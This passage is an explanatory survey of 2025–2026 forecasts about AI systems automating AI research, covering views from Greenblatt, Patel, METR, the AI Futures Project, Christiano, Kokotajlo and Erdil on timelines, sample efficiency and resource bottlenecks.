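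Automated AI research could make even a long series of small improvements look abrupt. If AI systems did the equivalent of four years of ordinary research in a few months, the threshold model's share would rise from 2% to nearly half in that time, without any single discovery causing the rise.

Greenblatt thought in 2025 that AI would probably automate AI research before it matched the best people at learning efficiently on the job. Developers could make up for poor sample efficiency by building many training environments, using more compute where feedback is scarce, and relying on far more data than a person sees. If that happens in that order, the AI systems that find a better learning algorithm would still learn inefficiently themselves.

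In December 2025, Patel found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could work out how to build human-level AI, which people had been trying to do for most of a century. He also noted that companies were teaching their models skills such as making a consultant's slides, which a model doesn't need in order to automate AI research. He took this as a sign that the companies expected their models to remain poor at learning such skills for themselves.

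In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November 2026, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected AI to then become at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

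Mathematics was a large part of the reason. Models had solved a Millennium Prize problem and hundreds of other important problems, mostly by persisting and connecting ideas from different fields. But they had shown little ability to ask deep new questions or invent new theories. Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model. A system that tries many ideas and measures the results could therefore be very valuable there, even if it learns poorly from experience.

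Patel still considers models poor learners, but he no longer expects this to prevent rapid progress. In his reply to objections later that month, he predicted that AI systems specialized in research would make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, a gap of about six years. At six times the usual speed, the threshold model would reach half in about eight months instead of four years.

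That calculation assumes that research on well-measured problems also improves learning on the job. Patel proposes general tests for researchers to aim for, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. The best models already match first-time players on the simple games of ARC-AGI-3, so this test would have to use longer games or check what a system retains. Patel also argues that breakthroughs tend to carry over to other problems, as the transformer did when it spread from translation to other text tasks and to images.

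Others revised their forecasts after METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, spent three months inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. invertedpassion advises some caution because Anthropic withheld much of the data from publication and was preparing to go public.

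Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded with a forecast from the AI Futures Project in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They consider AI researchers superhuman roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest among them, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Now all of them think it will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

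Byrnes uses Paul Christiano's earlier writing as the standard case for gradual progress. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that by November 2026 Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo told Patel that limitations such as data inefficiency would "melt away relatively quickly" after the automation of AI research. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the research will speed itself up so much. He gave only a 10–20% chance that better AI software would set off such an explosion within three years, using a fixed supply of computing and real-world data. His median date for full automation is 2040, though he still expects AI to beat any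 game on the Steam store in 2027 and to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

The disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil is partly about resources that research can't increase. A faster researcher may find a way to learn from 100 corrections instead of 10,000, but can't make a court rule sooner or an editor review more drafts. Even if a system gained the ability to learn an editor's job from 100 corrections overnight, it would still need four weeks to collect them at five drafts a day.
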